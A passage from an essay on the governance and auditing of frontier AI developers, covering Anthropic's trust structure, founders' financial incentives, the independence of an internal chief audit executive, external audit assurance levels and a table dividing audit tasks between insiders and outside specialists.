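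On paper, this is better than at a company where one founder elects the whole board. The trust will choose most of Anthropic's directors and can replace them if they ignore a serious audit finding. It can't fire the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An audit charter could allow the chief audit executive to write to the trustees if the board failed to act. The IIA's process for unacceptable risks ends at the board, so the company would have to add that step itself.

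Financial interests also create pressure to avoid audit findings that delay a release. The founders' stake of about 10% in Anthropic is worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times. If such a finding cut the share price by 5%, they would lose about $7.5 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which reduces their personal motive but not the company's commercial one. The auditors' own pay is easier to fix. An auditor with $4 million in company shares would lose $200,000 from the same fall, so the board should pay her in cash.

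A weakness of Standard 7.1 is that the chief audit executive reports on her own independence. If executives had captured her, she would probably still confirm that all is well. The audit committee could check more concrete signs, such as how many findings became milder between the first draft and the final report, which audits executives asked to postpone and whether those audits later went ahead, and whether the function has ever delayed a release. None of these proves capture, since managers sometimes correct real mistakes in a draft. But if ten of twelve serious findings became milder after a meeting with the head of research, the committee should ask to see the drafts.

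### Outside audits and the division of work

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose instead that outside auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels for these audits, from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

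The scale measures how well a finding can persuade an outsider, which the IIA's distinction between limited and reasonable assurance leaves out. An internal auditor can gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance and still be unable to persuade a stranger, because her employer pays her and could have shown her only selected records. An internal function could therefore not reach the top level alone, however good its staff. It could make that level easier to reach, since continuous verification needs someone to keep complete, dated records all year.

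Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. A more basic disagreement is about security. Gomez and colleagues treat wide access for outsiders as a serious risk, while Brundage and colleagues consider deep access essential to a credible audit. Both positions are reasonable, and how much access to give depends on the material. A vetted auditor can inspect test results in a secure room with little added danger, but sending her a copy of the weights would add a great deal.

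Some tasks clearly suit one side:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that every major change led to a new risk assessment | Insider | Needs the company's records throughout the year |
| Examine how staff use unreleased models | Insider | Outside evaluations mostly miss this stage |
| Receive confidential concerns from staff | Insider, with a route to someone outside | Can handle secret details, but staff may not trust a colleague |
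| Judge whether a biology test measures the real danger | Outside specialist | The employees who know enough probably designed the test |
| Tell the public whether the company kept its commitments | Outsider | The public has good reason to doubt an employee's report |
| Compile an independent list of risks | Both, separately | Insiders know the near misses; outsiders don't share the company's assumptions |

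The last task, compiling a list of risks, is the one most worth paying both the internal auditor and an outside team to do separately. The board can then compare their lists with each other and with the risk register. A risk that appears only on the outside team's list may reveal something that everyone in the company takes for granted. A developer that can afford only one of the two at first should probably appoint the chief audit executive, because outside specialists can come on short contracts, but somebody inside has to know which systems to show them.
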